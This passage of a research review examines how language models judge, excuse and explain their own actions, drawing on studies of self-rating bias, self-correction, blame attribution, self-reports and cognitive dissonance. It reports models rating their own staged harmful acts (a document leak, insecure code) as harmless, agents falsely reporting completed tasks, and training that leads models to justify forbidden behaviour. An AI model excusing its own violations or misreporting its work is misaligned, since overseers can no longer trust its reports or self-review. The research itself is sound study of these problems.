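A model might also have a good reason to trust its earlier actions. If it rarely clicks on phishing links, the fact that it clicked on this one is some evidence that the link was safe. A person who finds her signature on a contract may reason the same way. But she may have forgotten what she knew when she signed, while the model can still read the suspicious email. And in the code experiment, trusting its earlier work made GPT-5 less accurate.

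### Short tasks and staged violations

All of these tasks were short and artificial. None involved long sessions in which an agent takes many actions, or in which software replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary to save space. A summary might weaken the bias by removing the model's own words, or preserve it by recording that the model had decided the action was fine.

The serious violations were also mostly staged. The models wrote insecure code because someone had planted instructions to, and they clicked on phishing links because the experimenters made them. The document leak comes closest to a natural violation, since the model chose to forward the documents, but the company was simulated and the pressure was deliberate. Khullar and colleagues say they could study naturally arising, extremely misaligned actions only to a limited extent. It is therefore still uncertain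 whether a model would excuse a grave violation that nobody had prompted.

The researchers also left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or replaced the action with a safer one. This was hard to avoid because a model that denies clicking a link can't sensibly rate its click. But the models that object most strongly to an action may be the ones that disown it, in which case leaving out these cases would make models look more lenient than they generally are.

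### Telling a judge who the author is

Khullar and colleagues also asked models, in fresh conversations, to rate the risk of insecure patches that the prompt attributed to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings fell much further when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn. The researchers concluded that stating authorship does not reliably produce the bias.

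Chae and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their second experiment, which used the selections of story ingredients from the last section. For each of ten judges, they formed 40 pairs, each with one of the judge's own selections and one by another model. The judge had given both selections in a pair nearly the same score when it didn't know who had made them, so any later difference would be hard to attribute to quality.

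The judge then rated each selection individually on a scale from 1 to 7, under two labels, one describing it as "your own selection" and the other attributing it to "another language model". Half of the labels were false. With three repetitions of everything, this came to 4,800 ratings.

| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
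| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |

All ten judges gave higher scores when a selection was labeled as their own. The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the real author made almost no difference. The labels didn't include any model's name, so the reputation of a name such as Claude or Gemini can't explain the result.

Averaged over the ten judges, labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.15 points compared with no label, and labelling it as another model's lowered its score by 0.28. So about two thirds of the difference between the two labels came from marking down work attributed to other models. Six judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly did the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. Llama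 4 Maverick gave lower scores under either label.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after having another model rewrite them in a uniform style. The overall score was 0.20 points higher on a 10-point scale when a proposal was labeled as the judge's own. Scores for novelty and excitement also rose, but expected effectiveness barely moved and feasibility fell by 0.12, which isn't quite what one would expect if judges simply favored their own work.

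### Does stated authorship matter?

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A difference of 0.43 points on a 1-to-7 scale is about 7% of the scale's range, and the difference for research proposals is about 2%. Most of Khullar and colleagues' averages fell within a half-point band, which is 5% of their scale. The label could have had a small effect on their models, which the researchers reasonably described as negligible next to the much larger effect of position. Chae and colleagues had thousands of ratings of matched items, so they could more easily detect a small difference.

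If the results also really disagree, the difference between the tasks may be the reason. A patch either contains a vulnerability or doesn't, so authorship should have little effect on a judge that has found one. Nobody can check whether a set of story ingredients is original, so authorship can influence that judgment more. The research proposals fit this explanation loosely, since the label helped most on novelty and excitement and did not help on feasibility. Chae and colleagues note that their finding may not extend to tasks with checkable answers.

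The prompts were also worded differently. Chae and colleagues told the judge that it had made the selection earlier and had considered the ingredients "most useful" for writing a story. Khullar and colleagues asked a model to rate its action without suggesting that it had ever thought the action was good.

Some labels may also be more believable to a judge than others. Unlike the prewritten story ingredients, code has a style, and a model might detect when a label doesn't fit that style.

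Finally, Chae and colleagues tested a newer generation of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 2026. Newer models may be more influenced by what they are told about themselves, perhaps because developers train them to act as consistent agents over long tasks. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that stated identity mattered in earlier models too. When the researchers convinced one model that it was another, it favoured the assigned identity instead. This favouritism also influenced judgments about job candidates, security software proposals and medical chatbots. The result supports Chae and colleagues only indirectly, because the experiment changed which model the judge thought it was, while the other two changed who had supposedly written the work.

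A decisive experiment would have each model, old and new, rate both insecure patches and story ingredients under both sets of wording, with enough ratings to detect a difference of 2% of the scale. If the task explains the disagreement, labels should change the story ratings of old and new models alike but not their security ratings. If the model generation explains it, labels should change GPT-5.5's ratings on both tasks but GPT-5's on neither. The experiment should also place some patches in assistant turns, to check whether a label can ever affect ratings as much as that placement does.

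### The self-correction blind spot

Models also treat errors in their own replies differently from errors in a user's message when nobody asks for a rating. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's unfinished reply, then checked whether the model still reached the correct answer. In one example, the planted error is that 1 + 1 makes 3. The model corrects the answer to 2 when the error is in the user's message, but stops without correcting it when the error is in its own reply.

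Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% in 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from trivial arithmetic slips to real mistakes from model-written solutions. Two of Anthropic's closed models had smaller but still large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

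This is a weaker sign of leniency than a rating would be, because a model may leave an error alone after treating the reply as finished, without judging the error acceptable. The two conditions also differ in more than apparent authorship, since the model gets a new turn to respond only when the error is in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these influences and therefore makes claims about conversational role, not authorship. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by asking a follow-up question, which always gives the model a new turn.

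The 64.5% also comes from planted errors, so it doesn't measure how often models overlook their own mistakes. Models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made and left uncorrected when those errors were moved to a user's message. In those cases they evidently knew enough to correct themselves. The rest may be mistakes they couldn't recognise anywhere.

Tsui traces the blind spot largely to training data. In typical collections of example answers, the median answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median answers contain 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Even without training, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average across the models. Models that learn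 mostly from polished answers may rarely correct themselves because those answers contain few corrections.

Tsui also looked for a cause inside two small models. Their internal activity differed depending on whether an error was in the user's message or the model's own reply, and the average difference formed a consistent pattern across different kinds of problems. When Tsui shifted a model's activity toward the pattern for errors in users' messages, the model generally corrected more of the errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" hardly changed activity along this pattern but still produced corrections, so at least two mechanisms seem able to trigger them.

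Models that reason at length before answering had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies. However, extra reasoning didn't reliably make Claude Sonnet 4 a stricter judge of its own code. Timing may explain the difference. Reasoning models have learned to catch errors while they are still working, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked the model to judge finished work. One could test this by giving the same reasoning model the same error twice, once halfway through its answer and once in a completed answer that it has to rate.

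## How models explain and assign blame for their own failures

An excuse gives a reason to tolerate a failure, such as that the instructions were vague or that nobody was hurt. A lenient score, like the 0 out of 10 for risk that Claude Opus 4 gave its own document leak, gives no reason of this kind. A model could score its own work leniently without making excuses for it, or the reverse.

Excuses can also be true. If a program failed because the server was down, a programmer who blames the server is reporting what happened. To identify self-serving excuses, researchers need to compare how a model explains the same failure when it is presented as the model's own and as someone else's, or use failures whose cause they know.

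### Circumstances or character

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character, a pattern called the actor–observer asymmetry. For example, someone who snaps at a waiter might blame a long day, but think another person who does the same is rude. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Bertram Malle pooled the results of many studies and found that the overall effect was close to zero.

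The self-serving pattern is a different claim, that people credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances. A general habit of explaining one's own conduct by circumstances would produce the same excuses for failure, but it would also lead people to put their successes down to luck. If people are self-serving, the credit they take and the blame they avoid could cancel out in an average over successes and failures. Malle's result therefore counts against the general habit but leaves room for self-serving excuses.

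Models seem to explain other people's successes and failures in much the same way as their own. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) examined how models explain outcomes for people described to them. The models tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to external causes, though they gave marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. The models had no stake in these outcomes, so a model that blames its own failure on a difficult task may only be explaining it as it would explain most people's failures.

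### Who is to blame for a failed task?

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of the same failure under two different authors. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 short records of tasks that went wrong for debatable reasons. In one, someone asks an agent to clean up a file with many dead imports and unused functions. The agent removes twelve lines and doesn't update any tests. Perhaps the request was too vague, or the agent should have asked what "clean up" covered.

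Six models judged every record twice. The researchers told the model in one prompt that it had done the work itself, and in the other that it was reviewing another agent's work. Each time, the model had to choose between an internal cause, meaning the agent's own fault, and an external one, such as unclear instructions. The instructions came from a person in half of the records and from another agent in the rest.

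Li and colleagues report that models excused themselves but blamed the other agent for the same failure in 5% to 31% of records. An erratic model would sometimes do this by chance, so subtracting the records where the model did the reverse gives a fairer measure. The result equals the difference between how often the model blamed the other agent and how often it blamed itself. The table gives these rates, calculated from the published counts.

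| Model | Person's instructions, own failure | Person's instructions, another's failure | Agent's instructions, own failure | Agent's instructions, another's failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 99% | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 94% | 43% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 96% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 96% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 80% | 35% | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 92% | 32% | 53% |

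If r is the share of failures that a model blames on the agent, L is negative in all twelve comparisons, ranging from −4 to −26 percentage points, so every model was more lenient when told that the failure was its own. When a person gave the instructions, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent almost every time, whether or not it was told that the failure was its own, which left little room for a difference. When another agent gave the instructions, its L was −20 points, which was about average.

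These shifts look much larger than the effects of authorship labels in the last section, but the forced choice may exaggerate them. A model that holds the agent 52% responsible in one role and 48% in the other would give opposite answers. Because the records are ambiguous by design, many may fall near 50%.

One of the two prompts also cast the model as a reviewer, whose job is to find faults, so some of the difference in results may come from strict reviewing rather than authorship. The study had no condition in which a reviewer was told that the work was its own. None of the models had actually done the work they were shown, except possibly GPT-5.1, which wrote both sides of every record.

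Li and colleagues describe the actor–observer asymmetry in humans as well established and cite Malle's meta-analysis, although it found hardly any general asymmetry. Their records also contain only failures, for which the actor–observer asymmetry and the self-serving pattern predict the same thing, so the results fit either.

A later experiment used questions where the cause of a failure could be checked. Either the model lacked the evidence it needed, or it had the evidence and reasoned badly. This time the models were told to play a defensive executor or a critical observer, so any defensiveness was partly requested. On questions about financial reports, GLM-4.6 changed its verdict in 52.7% of cases when its role changed. Even so, fewer than half of these changes (24.8% of all cases) were self-serving, meaning that the model excused the executor when playing that role and blamed the executor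 when playing the observer.

### Credit and blame between partners

Testing for the self-serving pattern requires successes as well as failures. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used a game that produces both. Players choose one of nine places to look for food. Place x is worth x² points, but a predator is more likely to attack at higher-numbered places, and players lose points when attacked. They first learn the risks by playing 120 rounds alone.

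They then play 60 rounds with a partner. In each round, both players privately choose a place, the pair goes to the midpoint, and both receive the same result. After a success, each player rates their share of the credit from 0 (all my partner's) to 1 (all mine). After an attack, they divide the blame in the same way.

The researchers compared 764 people from an earlier experiment with 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B. On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit than blame, and the agents claimed 0.031 more. The two biases were about the same size relative to how much individuals varied (d = 0.48 for people and 0.43 for agents). Agents split the responsibility equally in 74% of rounds.

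If the two partners' claims are compatible, their shares should add up to 1. In the published averages for partners who chose different places, the partner who had chosen the safer one claimed 0.469 of the credit and the partner who had chosen the riskier one claimed 0.656, a total of about 1.12. They claimed 0.300 and 0.619 of the blame, which leaves about 8% unclaimed.

For the agents, the total was about 1.09 for credit and almost exactly 1 for blame. As a pair, they overclaimed credit but hardly avoided blame, so their bias looks more like boasting than making excuses. These totals combine averages over many players and are approximate.

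The bias was also less strongly related to how the agents treated their partners than it was in people. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences showed less bias (a correlation of −0.25). Among the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were.

### What a persona can show

The 800 agents were copies of one model with three personas. Each persona was a short instruction about risk. One, for example, described the agent as seeing risk-taking as worthwhile. None mentioned credit or blame, so the researchers found the bias without instructing the agents to show it.

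But the personas did determine much of the agents' other behaviour. In a trial of eight candidate personas, two made every agent stay at the safest place in every round. The variety among the agents therefore came largely from the personas the researchers gave them. The sample of 800 gives a precise estimate for one model under three instructions, but it provides little evidence of how much models differ from each other.

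Each agent saw its earlier choices only as entries in a table in the user's message. Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency when a model's action appeared in its own turn of the conversation, so the same game might produce a larger bias if the agents' choices were left in their own turns.

### Condemning someone who reasons alike

A double standard can also come from judging others harshly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked whether models condemn people for reasoning that the models use themselves. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The models estimated which one was the pilot, then revised the estimate after learning that one had spoken to air traffic control. Both models used the fact that most pilots are men.

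After answering some unrelated questions, the models read about Person X. He had learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and he said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated his statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People in an earlier version of the experiment gave median ratings of 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every question and Claude's was 1.

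Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the harsh ratings. In a pilot study, the models judged Person X without first making any estimates, and their median scores were again 2 and 1. Both models also said every time that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, so Person X was contradicting their stated view.

That view follows from other figures the models gave. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who has performed surgery is a doctor is

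P = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·n)

Here p is the probability that the person is a doctor before anyone mentions surgery, d is the share of doctors who perform surgery, and n is the share of nurses who do. In a separate experiment, the models almost always put n at zero. When n is zero, P is 1 for any p above zero, so a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are equally certain to be doctors.

Person X was wrong by those figures, so a low accuracy rating is consistent with them. Giving him the lowest possible rating for fairness may still be too harsh. But the study can't measure L, because the models never judged their own estimate the way they judged his statement.

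### Self-reports and behaviour

Models' self-reports include explanations of particular failures and answers to questions about what they are generally like. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about behaviour typical of chatbots, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers that nobody asked for, and put each question to 25 models 30 times. The answers were consistent and fell into five broad traits.

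He then had 151 people rate the same models' answers to ordinary requests. On average, a model's self-description correlated with its rated behaviour at only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them doesn't explain the low figure. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, though its confidence interval also included zero. The correlation for caution was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded.

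This gap means that a model's general description of itself is a poor guide to what it does. It isn't evidence that models flatter themselves, because a correlation only shows whether the models that score high on one measure also score high on the other. If every model exaggerated its virtues by the same amount, the correlation could still be perfect.

In the same study, the models' self-reports of responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to what the user needs, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who checked self-reports only against a model judge might wrongly conclude that they were accurate. With 25 models in the study, however, the difference between the two correlations was barely significant.

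To study what models deny about themselves, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, had models answer a questionnaire once as themselves and once as a typical person. One set of questions covered distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. In their first group of 41 models, the quarter least willing to claim such things averaged 0.19 agreement on distress when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person, on a scale from 0 to 1.

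One theory attributes models' self-descriptions to two effects of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training leads the model to describe itself in a warm, engaged way, and it may also suppress claims to troubling experiences or flaws. The first effect has more support, because warmth and related qualities rose in 62 of the 67 models that researchers compared before and after post-training.

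The second effect varied much more. In one Qwen model, willingness to claim troubling states fell from 0.47 to 0.08, but the average change across models was close to zero. The comparison is also imperfect because models without post-training can't follow a chat format and had to answer differently.

A model that denies a flaw it readily ascribes to a typical person is not necessarily applying a double standard. People do feel overwhelmed and anxious, and a model that says it doesn't may be right. It would be fairer to compare what a model says about itself with what it says about another model. Plisiecki and colleagues liken the denials to the socially desirable answers people give, except that whoever prepared the training data manages the impression. If so, the denials reflect what developers trained the model to say about itself, and they may have little to do with how it judges a particular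 act.

### Bandura's mechanisms in models

Distortion of consequences is the best documented of Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement in models' accounts of their own acts. For example, a model plays down the harm when it forwards documents itself and then rates the leak as harmless.

False reports of success may be another example. van Duijn and colleagues describe a two-week deployment in which twenty AI researchers interacted with autonomous agents that could send email and run commands. In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. These cases are weaker evidence of excuse-making, because an agent that failed to check its work would write the same report.

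There is also some evidence of moral justification. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that training can lead a model to reason toward a justification for whatever behaviour was rewarded. When later instructions forbade that behaviour, their models increasingly argued that it was acceptable and played down its harms.

However, models may give high-minded reasons out of habit, so these reasons don't always indicate an excuse. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted the explanations of 13 models into six stages of moral reasoning, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. All 13 models mostly gave explanations from the top two stages, and some did so even when the action they chose fitted a lower stage. A high-minded explanation might therefore be as likely to accompany a good choice as a bad one.

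The evidence for displacement of responsibility is more indirect. The models Li and colleagues tested blamed outside causes more often when told that a failure was their own, but they were choosing between only two options, and somebody else had written the work. In the half of the records where a person gave the instructions, blaming the instructions also meant blaming the person who received the poor result. This comes close to Bandura's attribution of blame to the victim, and most of the models did it fairly rarely.

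A model that wrongly blames a misleading document for its mistake may be unable to identify the cause, rather than lenient toward itself. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models can report which outside information influenced an answer, and no leading model did so accurately across different kinds of information. For tool outputs, metadata and claimed expertise, the smaller model Qwen3-8B reported an influence in about half of the cases where the information had made no difference.

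The more elaborate excuses come from role-play. To create training examples, Li and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to write as a frustrated executor with a self-serving bias, and suggested complaints about the retrieval system. *PRISON* (2025) had models play suspects in criminal scenarios and counted a statement as moral disengagement if the person mainly responsible for the crime tried to play down their own blame relative to that of someone or something else.

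That definition covers shifting blame to an accomplice or a victim, but it could miss relabeling the act, as when a thief calls stealing "borrowing". Role-play of this kind shows that models can write convincing excuses for a character, as a novelist can for a murderer. It doesn't show that they make such excuses for their own acts.

None of these studies reports a model using euphemistic labelling, advantageous comparison or dehumanization to excuse something it had done. There is also little evidence of diffusion of responsibility. The agents in the foraging game usually split the blame equally, but they had shared the decision.

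The methods may partly explain these gaps, because a model that can only give a number or choose between two causes cannot use a euphemism. A better test would have models explain real failures in their own words, once presented as their own and once as another agent's, and have people classify the excuses without knowing which version they were reading.

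## Do the human and the model bias have the same cause?

People and models both sometimes judge an act more leniently because it is their own, but the causes may differ. A remedy that works on people will work on models only if it acts on a cause that people and models share.

### Four candidate causes

A programmer who approves her own faulty patch may be protecting her self-image. She may be staying consistent with her decision to submit the patch, and so sees reasons why that decision was right. Or the code may look right to her simply because it is familiar.

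A language model might be lenient for any of these reasons, or for something that works like them. It might also be imitating people. Models learn to write from human text, in which people often defend what they did, so a model commenting on its own action may defend it too.

None of the four explanations is precise enough to predict a number, but they lead to different expectations.

| Cause | More thinking | Stating who the author is | Bad acts against good ones | Harsher on oneself |
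|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-image | More leniency, if excuses take thought | Large effect | More leniency for bad acts | When owning up looks better than denial |
| Consistency | Little change | Large effect if the judge believes it chose the act | Leniency for any choice, even a trivial one | When the judge has already criticised the act |
| Familiarity | Less leniency, as the judge checks the content | No effect | No difference between equally familiar acts | When the question is about novelty |
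| Imitation | Little change | Large effect | Same pattern as in human writing | Where people write modestly about themselves |

### Choices that people defend

Much of the research on consistency comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger thought that people feel uncomfortable when their actions contradict their beliefs, and relieve the discomfort by changing one or the other. Someone who cares about animals but eats meat can give up meat, or she can persuade herself that farm animals hardly suffer.

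Psychologists have tested the theory with two main designs. In the free-choice design, a participant rates several items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. Typically, her rating of the chosen item rises and her rating of the rejected one falls. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* mentions many concerns about this procedure's validity. One problem is that random variation in ratings can produce the typical result by itself. Suppose Anna rates a harbour poster and a mountain poster 7 each, although on most days she would give the harbour an 8 and the mountain a 6. She will probably choose the harbour, and her next ratings will probably be close to 8 and 6, even though choosing hasn't changed her preferences.

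The multiple-choice test by Khullar and colleagues used a version of this design. A model rated every option, picked one and rated them all again, and its rating of the option it had picked went up. The researchers also had models choose and rate again without presenting the chosen option as the model's own. Noise should affect both conditions, so it is less of a problem here.

People can also misremember the options after making a choice, recalling the one they took as better than it was or the ones they rejected as worse. This is called choice-supportive memory. Such memory errors can't explain why a model is lenient toward a patch that is still in the conversation, because the model reads the exact text again. If people and models share a bias toward their past choices, the shared cause is probably not memory.

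In the induced-compliance design, researchers get people to argue for something they oppose. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper in which college students wrote essays in favour of banning alcohol on campus. Students who wrote voluntarily changed their attitude to a ban more than students who felt forced. Dissonance theory predicts this difference because a student who was ordered to write can attribute the essay to the order, while a volunteer has to explain to herself why she wrote it.

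### The replication of induced compliance

*A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 1983 experiment across many laboratories. People who argued against their own views ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay. But the replication did not find the effect of choice, and Vaidis and colleagues question whether the design provides robust evidence for dissonance.

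The effect of choice was the main reason to think that discomfort was involved. If people's attitudes move just as far when they have no choice, a simpler explanation is that they think of arguments for a ban and find some of them convincing.

Defenders of Festinger's theory can argue that the instructions failed to make anyone feel free. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, discuss this among other explanations that critics proposed after seeing the results. This explanation may be right, but then the design has to be fixed before it can support the theory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* looks for evidence in studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and groups whose prophecies failed, and the theory could survive on evidence of that kind.

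The replication also makes dissonance a less secure explanation of why children in Mills's experiment became more lenient about cheating after they had cheated. It doesn't cast doubt on the change in their views.

### GPT-4o writes about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with the induced-compliance design. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated one about the normal distribution, and then rated Putin on four questions. The researchers asked it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. It still rated him higher after praising him and lower after criticising him.

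A second experiment, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice of essay. In one version, the researchers demanded a particular essay. In the other, they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely but that they already had plenty of one kind, so the other would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Demanded | "Freely chosen" |
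|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of Putin essay was 2.32 with a choice and 1.76 without one, so about three quarters of it didn't depend on choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that text earlier in a conversation may influence what a model writes later, and that this could explain that part of the gap. They argue that it can't explain the increase with choice, since the model had written an essay either way. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays' quality, and differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice.

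The claim that the effects are far larger in models than in people is misleading, because an effect size divides the shift in the answers by their spread. One model answering the same question 150 times will usually vary less than 150 people do, so the same shift produces a larger effect size.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment three times and added a version in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position in that version too. Cummins and colleagues conclude that dissonance isn't needed to explain the result, because a model's output depends on all the text in its context, whoever wrote it.

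Cummins and colleagues are right that the essay alone can shift the ratings, but they also claim that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. The code-review experiments contradict that claim, since moving a patch between turns usually mattered most when the judge had really written it. Cummins and colleagues also did not compare demanded essays with freely chosen ones, so they did not test the result that most needs explaining. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and his co-authors claim that new data invalidate the critics' evidence, and point out that they had said only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance.

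One experiment should vary both choice and authorship. If GPT-4o is staying consistent with its own choice, the words "freely choose" should increase the shift when the model writes the essay but not when the user then pastes one in. If they increase it in both cases, the wording is probably responsible. For example, the free-choice prompt also mentions which essay would be more useful, and a sycophantic model may respond to that.

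GPT-4o also fit dissonance theory better than people did in the large replication, where choice made no detectable difference. Its training text almost certainly includes many accounts of dissonance experiments, and Lehr and colleagues took their wording from such experiments. The model may therefore have learned to imitate what psychologists write about people rather than people's own excuses. An experiment with the same logic but an unfamiliar setting would help to test this, because a pattern learned from published accounts should be weaker there. However, if the replication failed only because its participants didn't feel they had a choice, people and GPT-4o may behave alike after all.

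### A model that believes it is another model

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, by Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji (another author of the Putin study), looks for something like a self-image in models. It reports 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model sees two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and writes one of the names after each word.

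On ChatGPT's public website, 98% of GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over Gemini. The figure fell to 53% through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o wasn't told which model it was. It rose to 94% when the researchers added a line identifying the model as ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini.

These percentages exaggerate the strength of the preference. In the 53% condition, results varied between conversations almost as much as mathematically possible (the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.47, and the maximum is 0.5). So in most conversations GPT-4o seems to have given nearly all the pleasant words to one name and nearly all the unpleasant words to the other, with roughly even odds on which name got the pleasant ones. The line about its identity may only have influenced which name that was, in a sorting that would have been lopsided anyway.

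The model's advice on practical decisions is a better guide to the size of the effect. In one scenario, GPT-4o rated the safety of medical chatbots on a 7-point scale. When it believed it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-based chatbot at 4.77 and a Gemini-based one at 4.61. When it believed it was Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12. Changing its identity moved its relative preference by 0.7 points. Across all such tests, a model had a 65.6% chance of favouring the option linked to its assigned identity, and an instruction to be neutral and unbiased reduced this only to 64.9%.

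Familiarity can't explain these shifts, because one line about identity doesn't change which names or products appeared in a model's training data. Models even favoured "Kingo", a model the researchers had invented, when told they were Kingo.

The researchers argue that models have a basic association between themselves and goodness, which attaches to whatever identity they are given. They also cite as evidence that models with no assigned identity still tended to match pleasant words with "me" and unpleasant ones with "them". They reject the idea that models were only playing a role, because the instruction to be unbiased should have changed the role. This reasoning is not conclusive, since many people who sincerely try to be unbiased still favour themselves, and a model that plays a person convincingly would do the same.

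A model might pick up an association between "me" and "good" from human writing. Imitation and self-image could then both be part of the explanation, because imitation would explain where the association came from and the association would explain the model's lenient ratings of its own conduct. People may have acquired the association in a different way, but it could still work similarly in people and models.

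These experiments don't show how much such an association contributes to self-leniency, because no model in them judged its own conduct. Rating a product that carries one's name is closer to favouring one's group than to excusing one's own conduct.

### More thinking

In one experiment, people stopped excusing their selfish choices when they had to remember seven digits, which suggests that excuses take effort. Models seem to be lenient without that effort. If they had to work out an excuse, they should be fair when they answer with a number straight away, but models without any hidden reasoning were lenient too. Longer reasoning had no consistent effect on a model's leniency toward its own code, though that result alone could also fit a model that uses its reasoning to defend itself.

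This difference between people and models is suggestive at best. The human result is uncertain, because a different way of tiring people made them more lenient. Cutting a model's reasoning budget is also a poor counterpart to giving people a memory load, because it shortens what the model writes before answering but may not limit what it can work out internally. A more informative test would compare ratings given alone with ratings given after a written explanation. If the leniency arises in the explanation, as Schwitzgebel's account of people would suggest, the ratings given alone should be fairer.

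The same results are modest evidence against familiarity as an explanation. A programmer who approves code because it looks familiar should judge it more accurately once she reads it line by line.

### Stating who the author is

Authorship labels slightly changed the scores for story ingredients, which familiarity alone can't explain, so something else must contribute at least in that case. But for insecure patches, telling the model that it wrote the patch had far less effect than placing the patch in the model's own earlier turn. This is hard to explain by self-image or imitation, because under either explanation "you wrote this" should have an effect.

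Consistency fits the two results better. A patch in an assistant turn is a record of what the model did, whereas a label is only a claim about what it did. Chae and colleagues' prompt also reminded the judge of a choice, as well as who the author was.

However, most of the labels' effect came from lower scores for work attributed to another model. Staying consistent with an earlier choice doesn't explain marking down work that was never part of that choice. It also doesn't explain why people rate political opponents more harshly. Some of what looks like leniency in both people and models may be distrust of others, which none of the four causes covers.

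Familiarity could also explain the effect of the assistant turn. A model has learned to predict its own replies, so its patch may be more predictable to it in the assistant turn than in a user's message. Another model's patch would be less predictable in either place. That would produce roughly the pattern that Khullar and colleagues found. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it on open models by measuring the perplexity of each patch in both positions. If leniency rises as perplexity falls, consistency may not be needed to explain the effect.

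### Bad acts and good ones

People see themselves more favourably than they see others mainly when it comes to bad acts, and models raise their ratings of their own code more when the code is wrong than when it is right. A motive to protect self-image would predict both findings, because only failures threaten self-image. But both could have other causes. Klein and Epley partly attribute the human pattern to people judging themselves by their intentions, and the model pattern may be a ceiling effect, with ratings of correct code already too high to rise much.

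Acts that are neither good nor bad separate the self-image explanation from the consistency explanation more clearly. A model that picks an answer to a question with no correct answer has done nothing shameful, yet it becomes more confident in its pick. Consistency predicts this, while self-image could explain it only if every answer were a matter of pride. In people, the closest comparison is the free-choice design with posters or similar goods, whose typical result may be partly noise. For such acts, then, consistency has better support in models than in people, even though psychologists developed the theory for people.

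### When the judge is harsher on itself

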